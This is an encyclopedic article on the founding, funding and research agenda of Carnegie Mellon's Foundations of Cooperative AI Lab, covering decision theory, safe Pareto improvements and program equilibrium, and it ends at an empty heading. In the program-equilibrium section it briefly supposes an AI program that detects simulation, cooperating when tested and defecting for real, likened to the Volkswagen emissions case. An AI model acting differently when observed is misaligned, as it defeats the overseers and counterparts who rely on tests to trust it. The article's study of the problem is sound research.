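# The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon: founding and history

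## What FOCAL is and how it was founded in 2021 and 2022

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group in the Computer Science Department of Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh. Its director is Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who has also held professorships in economics and philosophy. The lab's researchers study game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and are trying to rework it for advanced AI systems. In 2021 and 2022, as Conitzer was leaving Duke University for Carnegie Mellon, two philanthropic organisations gave $3.5 million to start the lab. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit, gave $3 million, and the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a London charity that CERR had endowed, gave $500,000.

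FOCAL aims to build a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI systems and, above all, to work out how such systems can come to cooperate, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*. Conitzer states the same goal in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Vincent Conitzer* and adds five lines of research: the design of preferences, beliefs and identities for AI systems; open-source game theory, in which players can read each other's code, together with commitments among several parties; the foundations of multi-agent learning, in which several systems learn in each other's presence; the decision theory that underlies game theory; and self-locating beliefs, meaning what an agent should believe when it cannot tell which of several copies it is.

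### Games, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. It covers everything the player cares about, so a generous player can get a high payoff when someone else does well. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, though the outcome may be bad for all of them.

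The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example of a bad one. Two players choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

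If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Player 1 therefore does better by defecting whatever player 2 does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true for player 2. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if they both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because in any other cell at least one player gains by switching.

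The standard remedy in game theory is to repeat the game. Suppose each player follows a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects once and then defect forever, and that a payoff one round later counts for only a fraction γ of a payoff now. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now yields 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total worth of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is one third or more, so two players who care enough about the future can sustain it. This remedy fails when the players meet only once. Much of FOCAL's research concerns other remedies, some of which suit software far better than people.

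Cooperative AI is research on making AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and on using AI to help people cooperate among themselves. The term can be confused with "cooperative game theory", an older field that studies coalitions whose members can enforce their agreements. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that their approach to cooperative AI relies mainly on noncooperative game theory, in which each player acts alone and cooperation has to come about without an enforcer.

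### From a workshop to a lab

Conitzer came to the lab through a small group of researchers who were trying to establish cooperative AI as a field. On 12 December 2020 they held a one-day online workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Conitzer was one of nine organisers. The others included Thore Graepel of the AI company DeepMind, Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic. *Cooperative AI*, their call for papers, described an opportunity for AI researchers to concentrate on problems in which agents seek to improve their welfare jointly. It proposed organising the work around four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and negotiating bargains and institutions.

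The workshop's programme, which the Cooperative AI Foundation still keeps online, extended well beyond computer science. The keynote speakers included James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for work on conflict between states, and Hadfield, who spoke on the norms and institutions that make cooperation possible. The organisers also wanted research on the possible downsides of cooperative skill, such as collusion and coercion. Three days after the workshop, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out an agenda for the field. Its eight authors included four of the workshop's organisers but not Conitzer.

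On 4 May 2021, *Nature* published "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", a commentary by six people who had organised the workshop with Conitzer. They called for more research on cooperative games and on norms, and for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists. They also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which, by its own account, began with a $15 million commitment from CERR.

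CERR's founders set it up in 2019, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum. The forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. CERR described its purpose as improving the quality of life of future generations, and it made grants in fields ranging from game theory to population ethics. Earlier versions of the wiki entry put its equity at around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, most of it in assets that CERR could not easily sell. By July 2022 the figure was about $200 million.

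That same September, CERR committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon to help establish FOCAL, about 0.5% of CERR's equity at the time. CAIF gave another $500,000, its first major grant, and announced it together with $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt, a researcher on multi-agent learning at Oxford. In the same notice, CAIF advertised postdoctoral positions at FOCAL and encouraged prospective doctoral students to apply, so recruitment began while the lab's director was still at Duke.

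Carnegie Mellon published its own announcement, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, in February 2022. The university named both gifts and said that Conitzer would arrive in the autumn, with a main appointment in computer science and secondary ones in machine learning, philosophy and the business school.

Conitzer was returning to Carnegie Mellon, where he had earned his doctorate in 2006 under the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, with a dissertation on using computers to combine many people's preferences. He had gone straight from there to Duke, where he stayed until 2022 and then kept an adjunct professorship, according to Duke University's *Vincent Conitzer*. He also kept a part-time post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where he is head of technical AI engagement. Two of his doctoral students became students at Carnegie Mellon, including Caspar Oesterheld,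 with whom he had already written on decision theory and on games between delegated agents.

The gifts were large compared with Conitzer's earlier funding. The largest earlier award he lists for his own group is $1 million over five years, from the US Army Research Office in 2012. His grants from the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, were mostly $400,000 or $500,000 over three to five years.

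### Which date counts as the beginning

Sources differ on when FOCAL began. Conitzer's CV lists both gifts as starting in January 2022 and running for three to five years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants dates its own grant from 2021 to 2025. The wiki entry dates CERR's commitment to September 2021, and the university made its public announcement in February 2022.

These dates are compatible because they mark different steps. CERR pledged its money in September 2021. CAIF's "2021" is most likely the year it approved its grant, though it does not say so. Conitzer counts the funding as having begun in January 2022, when he was still at Duke. CAIF listed him under Duke and Oxford when he gave a seminar there on 20 January. The publicity followed in February, and Conitzer moved to Pittsburgh in the autumn. The end dates are also compatible, since three to five years of funding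 from January 2022 would end between the start of 2025 and the start of 2027, and CAIF gives an end date of 2025.

So the funders created FOCAL on paper in 2021, and it became a working group at Carnegie Mellon in the course of 2022.

The published totals do not show how the $500,000 grant to FOCAL was paid. According to the register of the Charity Commission for England and Wales, CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021 (*Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*) but was registered as a charity only on 12 December 2022 (*Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*), ten months after Carnegie Mellon had announced the gift. CAIF spent only about £91,500 in the financial period to the end of 2022 (*Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*), so most of the grant cannot appear in that period's spending. CAIF may have paid in instalments (it spent £2.35 million in 2023), or CERR may have paid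 part of the sum on its behalf.

### The reasons they gave

Conitzer gave his own reason to the university's press office in early 2022. Independent AI systems did not yet interact often, he said, but "we're going to see a lot more in the future", and people would leave more decisions to them. Carnegie Mellon University presented the appointment largely as one in ethics. It gave examples of decisions that people cannot make quickly enough or in large enough numbers, such as what a self-driving car should do when it has no time to ask its passenger, how to moderate social media, and how to match organ donors with patients. Conitzer added that computer science students needed more teaching in ethics, which was hard to provide because high-level moral principles are difficult to reconcile with the precision that code requires. There is less information about why he chose Carnegie Mellon. The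 announcement mentions the university's strength in computer science and the colleagues he already had there, and Sandholm said he was "thrilled" to have recruited his former student.

CERR's reason was that AI would play a growing part in society over the coming decades and that cooperative intelligence should be an important part of it. CAIF wanted firm foundations for the way AI systems deal with each other and with people. In its later list of grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation says more bluntly that the research is meant to show how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Conitzer likewise answers a question about existential safety, meaning the prevention of harm on the scale of human extinction. FOCAL's funders had longer-term and much larger dangers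 in mind than the press release suggests, since it makes FOCAL sound like a lab for the ethics of everyday algorithms.

### How close the funders and the lab were

For practical purposes, FOCAL had a single original donor, CERR. CERR gave six sevenths of the founding money directly. CAIF gave the rest, and the only backing CAIF had announced at its launch was $15 million from CERR.

An archived early page of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) names five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairí Donnelly. The first four had organised the 2020 workshop with Conitzer. Donnelly was president of the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), according to its *Transparency* (2021). CAIF's first major grant went to Conitzer, who has been an adviser to CAIF since 2021, the year to which it dates the grant. His CV describes him as CAIF's "first core advisor".

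Neither CERR nor CAIF appears to have published an account of how it chose FOCAL, whether it considered other candidates, or whether anyone recused themselves. CAIF was not running an open competition when it announced the grant, since it said in the same notice that it could not yet take applications, except for small grants in urgent or exceptional cases. The Charity Commission now lists a conflict-of-interest policy for CAIF, but CAIF joined the charity register only after the award.

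CERR became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later Macroscopic Ventures, but it has kept its links to the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the EA Forum's entry *Macroscopic Ventures*, last edited in April 2026, the funder gave around $30 million in 2025 and still sees cooperative AI as one way to reduce the risk of conflict. The foundation now credits its original $15 million to Macroscopic. It lists Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, as a trustee, and Conitzer as an adviser.

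None of this is evidence that the money went to the wrong person. Conitzer was a fellow of the two main learned societies in his field and had won a leading prize for research on autonomous agents in 2021. A foundation would have had trouble finding a game theorist of that rank who was interested in cooperative AI and whom its trustees did not know. Still, the grants are weak evidence that anyone outside this circle had examined the plan for the lab and thought it the best use of $3.5 million. Carnegie Mellon's decision to hire Conitzer is somewhat stronger evidence, although the colleague it quoted praising him was his doctoral adviser.

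## The research at Duke from which the lab grew

For most of his career, Conitzer wrote algorithms to solve games whose players and payoffs were already specified. In 2006 he and Sandholm published a method for computing the best strategy for a player who can commit to it in advance. Researchers later used calculations of this kind to plan security at Los Angeles airport and patrols by the US Coast Guard. Between 2014 and 2016 Conitzer was still giving tutorials called "Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions".

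Two side interests led Conitzer to ask where a game's players and payoffs should come from. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave him and the Duke philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong $200,000 to study how to build ethics into AI, which raised the question of whose values a machine should act on. The same year, he published three philosophy papers about what an agent should believe when it has lost track of where it is in time. The National Science Foundation then funded a project that combined the two interests, titled "Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence". According to his CV, the award was worth $400,000 over three years from September 2018. According to the abstract, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, AI researchers have to take part in such design decisions because they understand how the systems work, but they lack rigorous frameworks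 for making them.

### An agenda for designing agents

*Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) set out the agenda in four pages. Economists usually take an agent's preferences and beliefs as given and assume that the boundaries between agents are clear, but whoever builds an AI system has to decide these things.

If a system acts for many people, its designers might learn their preferences by asking each person for relative judgments, for example that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another, and then combine the answers. Each person's answers should be consistent. If a unit of A is worth x units of B, and a unit of B is worth y units of C, then a unit of A should be worth xy units of C. Combining many people's answers is harder, and Conitzer wanted to adapt voting theory to do it.

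It can also be unclear what counts as a single agent. A self-driving car may get its software from the same source as thousands of others and send its data back there, so the agent could be each car or the whole fleet. The owner may still expect the car to put her safety first and keep her location private. Designers can treat the cars as one agent for some purposes and as separate agents for others, for example by letting them share all their data but make decisions selfishly. Unlike with a person, designers can also choose what each part of the system remembers.

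Such cars also raise a problem for decision theory. Suppose two cars of the same make meet, and each can drive aggressively or defensively. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with aggression as defection. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Neither car's choice affects the other's, so each should drive aggressively. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge each act by what it would expect to happen given that it had chosen that act. Because the cars run the same algorithm, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so both should drive defensively.

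Conitzer thought there was something right about the second answer, but he didn't endorse evidential decision theory, which he had argued against in 2015. He also doubted functional decision theory, a newer rival in which agents consider logical links between their decisions and generally act as they would have committed themselves to act. In his counterexample, an entity that predicts your actions perfectly pays you $100 if it expects that you would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. As he reads the theory, you should cause the disaster even if you first hear of the offer after the entity has decided not to pay. He found that unacceptable and suggested building up from theories for restricted settings such as security.

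The agenda's last topic, belief, also has a driving example. A car's AI steps in only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI steps in, it has to judge how likely it is that the driver is careful. One possible answer is one third, because only a third of all the dangerous situations involve careful drivers. Another is one half, because the AI knew all along that it would have to step in at some point, so arguably it has learned nothing. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem and still disagree about it. Conitzer suggested that designers may not need to settle the matter, as long as they pair whichever belief they choose with a suitable decision theory.

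The agenda therefore included most of what FOCAL later took up, but it was not yet organised around cooperation. Conitzer did not present it as a response to catastrophic risk either. He called the debate about the goals of superintelligent AI a set of "intriguing thought experiments" and complained that most of the proposals were hard to evaluate.

He gave a tutorial on the agenda at a conference on autonomous agents in Montréal in May 2019, and four more at other conferences between February 2021 and July 2022. In April 2021 he gave a talk on "New Design Decisions for Modern AI Agents" at Carnegie Mellon, ten months before the university announced that it had hired him.

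### Caspar Oesterheld

Oesterheld became Conitzer's doctoral student in 2018. He already had a paper of his own that year, "Robust program equilibrium", about games between computer programs that can read or run one another, and Conitzer cited it in the agenda. Oesterheld's interest in decision theory began earlier. Judging by its web address, an essay by Paul Almond was on Oesterheld's personal site by December 2016, and its title states that evidential decision theory is correct.

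Conitzer's CV lists Caspar Oesterheld as a Carnegie Mellon student from "2018—present". That can't be true of the whole period, since Conitzer was at Duke until 2022. Underline's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a speaker page for a talk on a 2021 paper, gives his affiliation as Duke University. Another Underline page with the same title, for his later talks, lists him at Carnegie Mellon. He almost certainly began at Duke and moved with his adviser, and the CV gives his affiliation at the time Conitzer updated it. He finished the doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile on the site of a training programme for AI safety researchers.

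### Taking money from causal decision theorists

The pair's best-known early paper attacks causal decision theory. It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since their choice can't change what is already inside. They tend to end up poorer than people who take one box, but they can answer that the predictor gave them worse options.

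In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case where that answer fails because the agent can walk away at no cost and still chooses to lose money. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

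Before deciding, the buyer assigns a probability to each possible prediction: p₁ that he takes the first box, p₂ that he takes the second and p₀ that he takes neither. The first box is full unless the seller predicted he would take it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. The second box's chance is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of one half or more. The expected profit from buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under causal decision theory, he should buy, because his purchase can't change what is inside.

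The seller, however, calculates that whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left it empty. The box therefore holds an average of $0.75 (25% of $3), and he pays $1 for it, so he loses $0.25 on average. He agrees with her as soon as he has paid, because he can infer from his own choice what she probably predicted. Under evidential decision theory, he would take that information into account before choosing and keep his money.

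The seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least five cents, while the seller pays out about $0.95 on average (45% of $2.10) for every dollar she takes.

In a second version, the buyer's loss is certain rather than expected. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He loses $0.20, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

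### How good is the argument?

A defender would find it hard to maintain that nobody can predict human buyers in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after a series of other games. A simple rule based on the earlier games would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, though this figure is probably too high because Shafir and Tversky found the rule in the same data. The 2026 paper also points out that a participant who knows too much about the method of prediction is no longer in Newcomb's problem. The box seller has a similar weakness, because a buyer who knew which box she tended to fill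 for people like him could take that one.

The objection is even weaker for software. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can run it to see what it will do. A buyer could protect himself by tossing a coin she can't predict, but if she can see him toss it and empties the boxes when he does, causal decision theory recommends against tossing it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the most direct reply in a blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objects that the argument works only against a version of causal decision theory that relies on the beliefs the buyer had before he began to deliberate. On the version Schwarz prefers, a choice has to look best at the moment of choosing. Buying the first box fails this test because a buyer about to take it should think it is probably empty and the other full. Buying the second fails for the same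 reason. Declining fails too, because a buyer about to decline should think that both boxes are probably full. The rational buyer therefore stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes money on average, does better than the evidential decision theorist and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

This is a good answer for a buyer who can make her choice hard for the seller to predict. If she can foresee the outcome, Schwarz concedes that no choice is stable. He then says that buying nothing is intuitively better, or that perhaps rationality doesn't settle what to do. But the intuition needs a rule to support it, and his theory doesn't supply one. His reply is therefore weakest for predictable programs, the agents Conitzer most wanted a theory for.

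Others have defended causal decision theory against similar cases. In *Escaping the Cycle* (*Mind*, 2021), Gallow argues that being exploitable over a series of choices can be less damning than it looks. As Schwarz summarises it, a person at different times is like several people, who can ruin each other without any of them being irrational. That may help with the Monday offer, but not with the original one, which involves only a single choice. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) considers a case much like the box sale in which the agent can also take a safe $40, and shows that a sufficiently cautious causal decision theorist may take it. Solomon grants that even a cautious agent will take a box if she is sure enough that the predictor expected her to take the $40.

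Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to the orthodox theory. They also describe a way to repair the theory, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. This buyer declines to buy the boxes but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The paper therefore makes a strong case against one standard formulation, but a weaker one against the causal approach as a whole. The National Science Foundation award paid for the work, and Oxford University Press put the paper on its "Best of Philosophy" list for 2021.

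### Safe Pareto improvements

The pair's other 2021 paper, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, is closer to the lab's eventual subject. It is about whether people who send representatives to play a game for them can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is sure to benefit.

Changing a game usually helps some players and hurts others, depending on how they would have played the old one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which builds on the paper, gives the example of someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both suffer if neither does. The game has several equilibria, and whether $5 each is better depends on which one Alice and Bob would reach. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It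 is safe if one can be sure of this without knowing how the original game would have gone.

An invented dispute shows how this can work. Two companies send software negotiators to settle who owns a trademark. Each negotiator can demand the trademark or yield, and can come with or without lawyers. If only one side has lawyers, it gets 5 and the other gets −1, whatever they demand. If neither or both have lawyers, the payoffs are these:

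| What the negotiators do | Both have lawyers | Neither has lawyers: true payoffs | Neither has lawyers: payoffs the negotiators are told to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −6, −6 | 1, 1 | −6, −6 |
| First demands, second yields | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both yield | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Left to themselves, both negotiators bring lawyers, because a negotiator does better by bringing lawyers and yielding than by doing anything without them. They then play the game in the first column of payoffs, which ends in a ruinous lawsuit if both demand.

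The companies now agree that each will tell its negotiator to leave the lawyers at home and to act as if each side would still lose 6 when their demands clash. The negotiators pursue the payoffs in the last column, which are the same as those in the first, so they should make the same demands and concessions as before. But the companies receive the true payoffs in the middle column. If the negotiators would have clashed, each company now gets 1 instead of losing 6. In every other case, both get what they would have got before. Neither company can end up worse off, and neither has to predict what the negotiators will do.

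The false payoff is essential. If the negotiators knew that a clash without lawyers was worth 1 to each side, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did. Both would demand and get 1, leaving a company that would have won 4 in the original game worse off. The instructions keep the fear of a clash, which makes negotiators yield, but remove most of the damage a clash would do.

The guarantee depends on the negotiators playing the two games alike. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the assumption that if two games have the same structure once their options are relabelled, and neither contains an option that is always worse than another, then their outcomes correspond under some such relabelling. This is reasonable for a program that uses only the numbers, but less so for human negotiators, who would know that the clash was harmless and might start to demand more.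 The argument also assumes that a negotiator never picks an option that is always worse than another.

The companies must also be able to trust each other's instructions. If one negotiator leaves the lawyers behind and the other doesn't, the first company gets −1. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses another approach, called renegotiation. Each player submits a program that first works out how the default programs would have played. If the result would be wasteful, the program moves to an outcome that is better for both players, provided the other player's program does the same. Researchers are still studying how widely the idea applies, as in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026).

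### "AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us"

In October 2021, a month after CERR's pledge, Conitzer gave a keynote with this title at a conference on game theory and security. In January 2022 he gave the talk again to open the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series, with the computer scientists Edith Elkind and Joseph Halpern as discussants. By July 2022 he had given it ten times, including at an AI safety seminar run with DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that works on keeping AI under human control.

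The title sums up much of the work at Duke. Game theorists developed their subject largely with people in mind, but software can show others its source code, forget something on request and meet an exact copy of itself, which people can't do. Two cars that run the same program have a reason to drive defensively that two human drivers lack, and a company can give a negotiating program a false payoff that a human negotiator would see through. Conitzer's slides for a 2023 summer school, *Social Choice for Moral AI*, open with two self-driving cars that don't cooperate. They threaten each other on the road, and one accuses the other of bluffing.

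The "may" in the title matters, though, because others can predict a program they can read, and the box seller profits from buyers she can predict.

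## The lab's mission: the case for it and the doubts

The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its grant notice, described FOCAL's goal as creating "foundations of game theory appropriate for advanced, autonomous AI agents". This goal implies that existing game theory doesn't suit such agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld gave their reasons in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the research agenda they presented in 2023 at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

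### Why interactions between AI systems could go wrong

Conitzer warns in his Future of Life Institute profile that people will have little or no chance to step in when AI systems deal with each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect such encounters on the roads, in electricity grids and in war. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 9% in a very short time and high-speed trading programs played a major part.

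In a talk in December 2023, Conitzer called such events "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and described a more comic one. Two sellers on Amazon were each asking millions of dollars for a new copy of a genetics book, *The Making of a Fly*, while an old copy cost about $35. One seller's software set its price at a little over 0.99 times the competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software multiplied the competitor's price by about 1.27, perhaps because that seller had no copy and hoped to resell the competitor's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter. At that rate, a $35 book would reach $24 million, the highest price Conitzer mentions, in about 60 rounds.

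Both cases show that simple programs can produce results nobody wanted. They are weaker evidence that a new game theory is needed, since the booksellers' programs weren't reasoning about each other and a price cap would have stopped them.

The agenda's main argument uses a game in which two AI agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen the lower quality, which they split if they choose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive exists at every level above 0, because an agent that drops one step below the other loses one point of quality and gains two points of bonus. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each and leaves people with a worthless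 service.

This is a version of the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. The result is the same if the top quality is 1,000 instead of 7, although the bonus of 4 is then so small by comparison that the agents' payoffs are almost identical to what people want. Conitzer concluded in the talk that "aligning individual AI systems is not enough". A single designer could remove the bonus from both agents, but the same payoffs can also describe agents that belong to two groups of people whose aims differ slightly, and removing the bonus is harder in that case.

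### What software makes possible

Conitzer and Oesterheld list ways out of such games, starting with ones that also work for people. One is to play the game repeatedly. This can't help in a nuclear war, which would happen only once, and in other cases it can fail abruptly. In an earlier model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network heard about each other's defections. As conditions gradually changed, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all the players to none.

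Players can also disarm before a game by taking turns giving up some of their options. Each step has to be verifiable, and the steps have to be scheduled so that nobody gains by stopping halfway. Software may be better at this than people, because its owners can commit to code that rules out particular behaviour.

Other possibilities depend on an agent not knowing whether it is in a simulation. In the trust game, one player can give $10 to another, who receives $30 and may send some of it back. A selfish recipient keeps everything, so a giver who foresees this gives nothing. But suppose the giver can first simulate the recipient. A recipient program holding $30 may be inside the simulation, where sending back $15 persuades the giver to hand over the real money. How much it should return depends on the probability it assigns to being simulated. This is another form of the forgetful car problem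 from the 2019 agenda. A financial regulator could exploit the same uncertainty by placing copies of trading programs in a simulated market and fining their owners for what the copies do.

Most of these methods allow many equilibria, good and bad, so the players still have to settle on one. If each aims for the equilibrium it slightly prefers, their combined choices may not be an equilibrium. Standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection even where cooperative equilibria exist.

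### A program that copies its opponent

The agenda's most distinctive proposal is for agents to read each other's code. Suppose two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Each values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight warming, each gets 40,000, since it benefits from both donations. If one cleans streets while the other fights warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without further help both clean streets.

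Now suppose an AI program manages each fund and donors insist on seeing the code. Each owner submits a program, each program receives the other's code, and the programs then choose. Game theorists call the pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither owner could gain by submitting a different one.

A simple program equilibrium has been known since the 1980s. Each owner submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Neither owner gains by submitting anything else. The arrangement is fragile because, as Oesterheld pointed out in a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), one extra space in either program would make both defect.

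In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a sturdier program. With a small probability e, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the other player, and copies the result. It resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If it always simulated its opponent, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Because there is a small chance of cooperating outright at each step, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and every program above it copies that answer.

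To see why cooperation is the best reply, take the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 from the prisoner's dilemma above and suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. Cooperating costs the opponent 1 whatever the program does, since it gets 3 instead of 4 or 0 instead of 1. The program's cooperation is worth 3 to the opponent. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

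1 + 3[e + (1 − e)q] − q = 1 + 3e + q(2 − 3e).

When e is below two thirds, the last bracket is positive and the payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best by cooperating every time, earning a payoff of 3. Two owners who both submit Oesterheld's program are therefore in equilibrium, and their programs cooperate.

The choice of e is a trade-off between computing time and protection against defectors:

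| e | Average number of nested simulations when two such programs meet | Payoff to an opponent that always defects | Program's payoff against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Filan objected that a small e makes the programs do a lot of pointless work. Oesterheld answered that a program could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running every simulation.

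All this assumes a great deal of access, because each program must have the actual code that will make the other's decision and be able to run it to the end. The opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could cooperate in the simulation, defect in reality and collect 4. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected laboratory tests and polluted less during them.

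The program doesn't have to analyze its opponent. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Two of these cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Running one is much easier. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that his program and a proof-based one also form a cooperative equilibrium, so their owners don't have to agree on a method.

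With three players, the original program no longer works. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, every simulation starts an average of 2 − 2e new ones. That is more than one whenever e is below a half, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many layers of simulation to run, then passes on a shortened version so that the next layer runs fewer. With this shared sequence, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could force it down to. Without shared random numbers, the programs cannot reach some of the equilibria that other kinds of program can.

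### The wider programme

FOCAL's agenda is narrower than that of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe and colleagues wrote mainly as machine learning specialists and wanted training environments where systems could learn to cooperate and researchers could measure the results.

Their main example is traffic. A self-driving car has to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have noticed it. It has to communicate, for instance by telling the cars behind that it is waiting for a parking space. It would let those cars pass if they could commit to leaving the space free. All drivers might gain from a new institution, such as a better system of congestion charges. Dafoe and colleagues find the same four needs in pandemic preparation, where countries must admit to outbreaks and keep promises to share supplies even when a crisis tempts them not to.

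Program equilibrium is mostly about commitment and an extreme form of understanding, in which each player has the other's code. It leaves out much of what communication and institutions do. For example, two owners who want to submit identical programs have to talk first, and somebody has to check that the published code is the code in use. The wider programme includes work on communication and institutions, and FOCAL's theory is unlikely to be of practical use without it.

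### Will agents be able to read each other?

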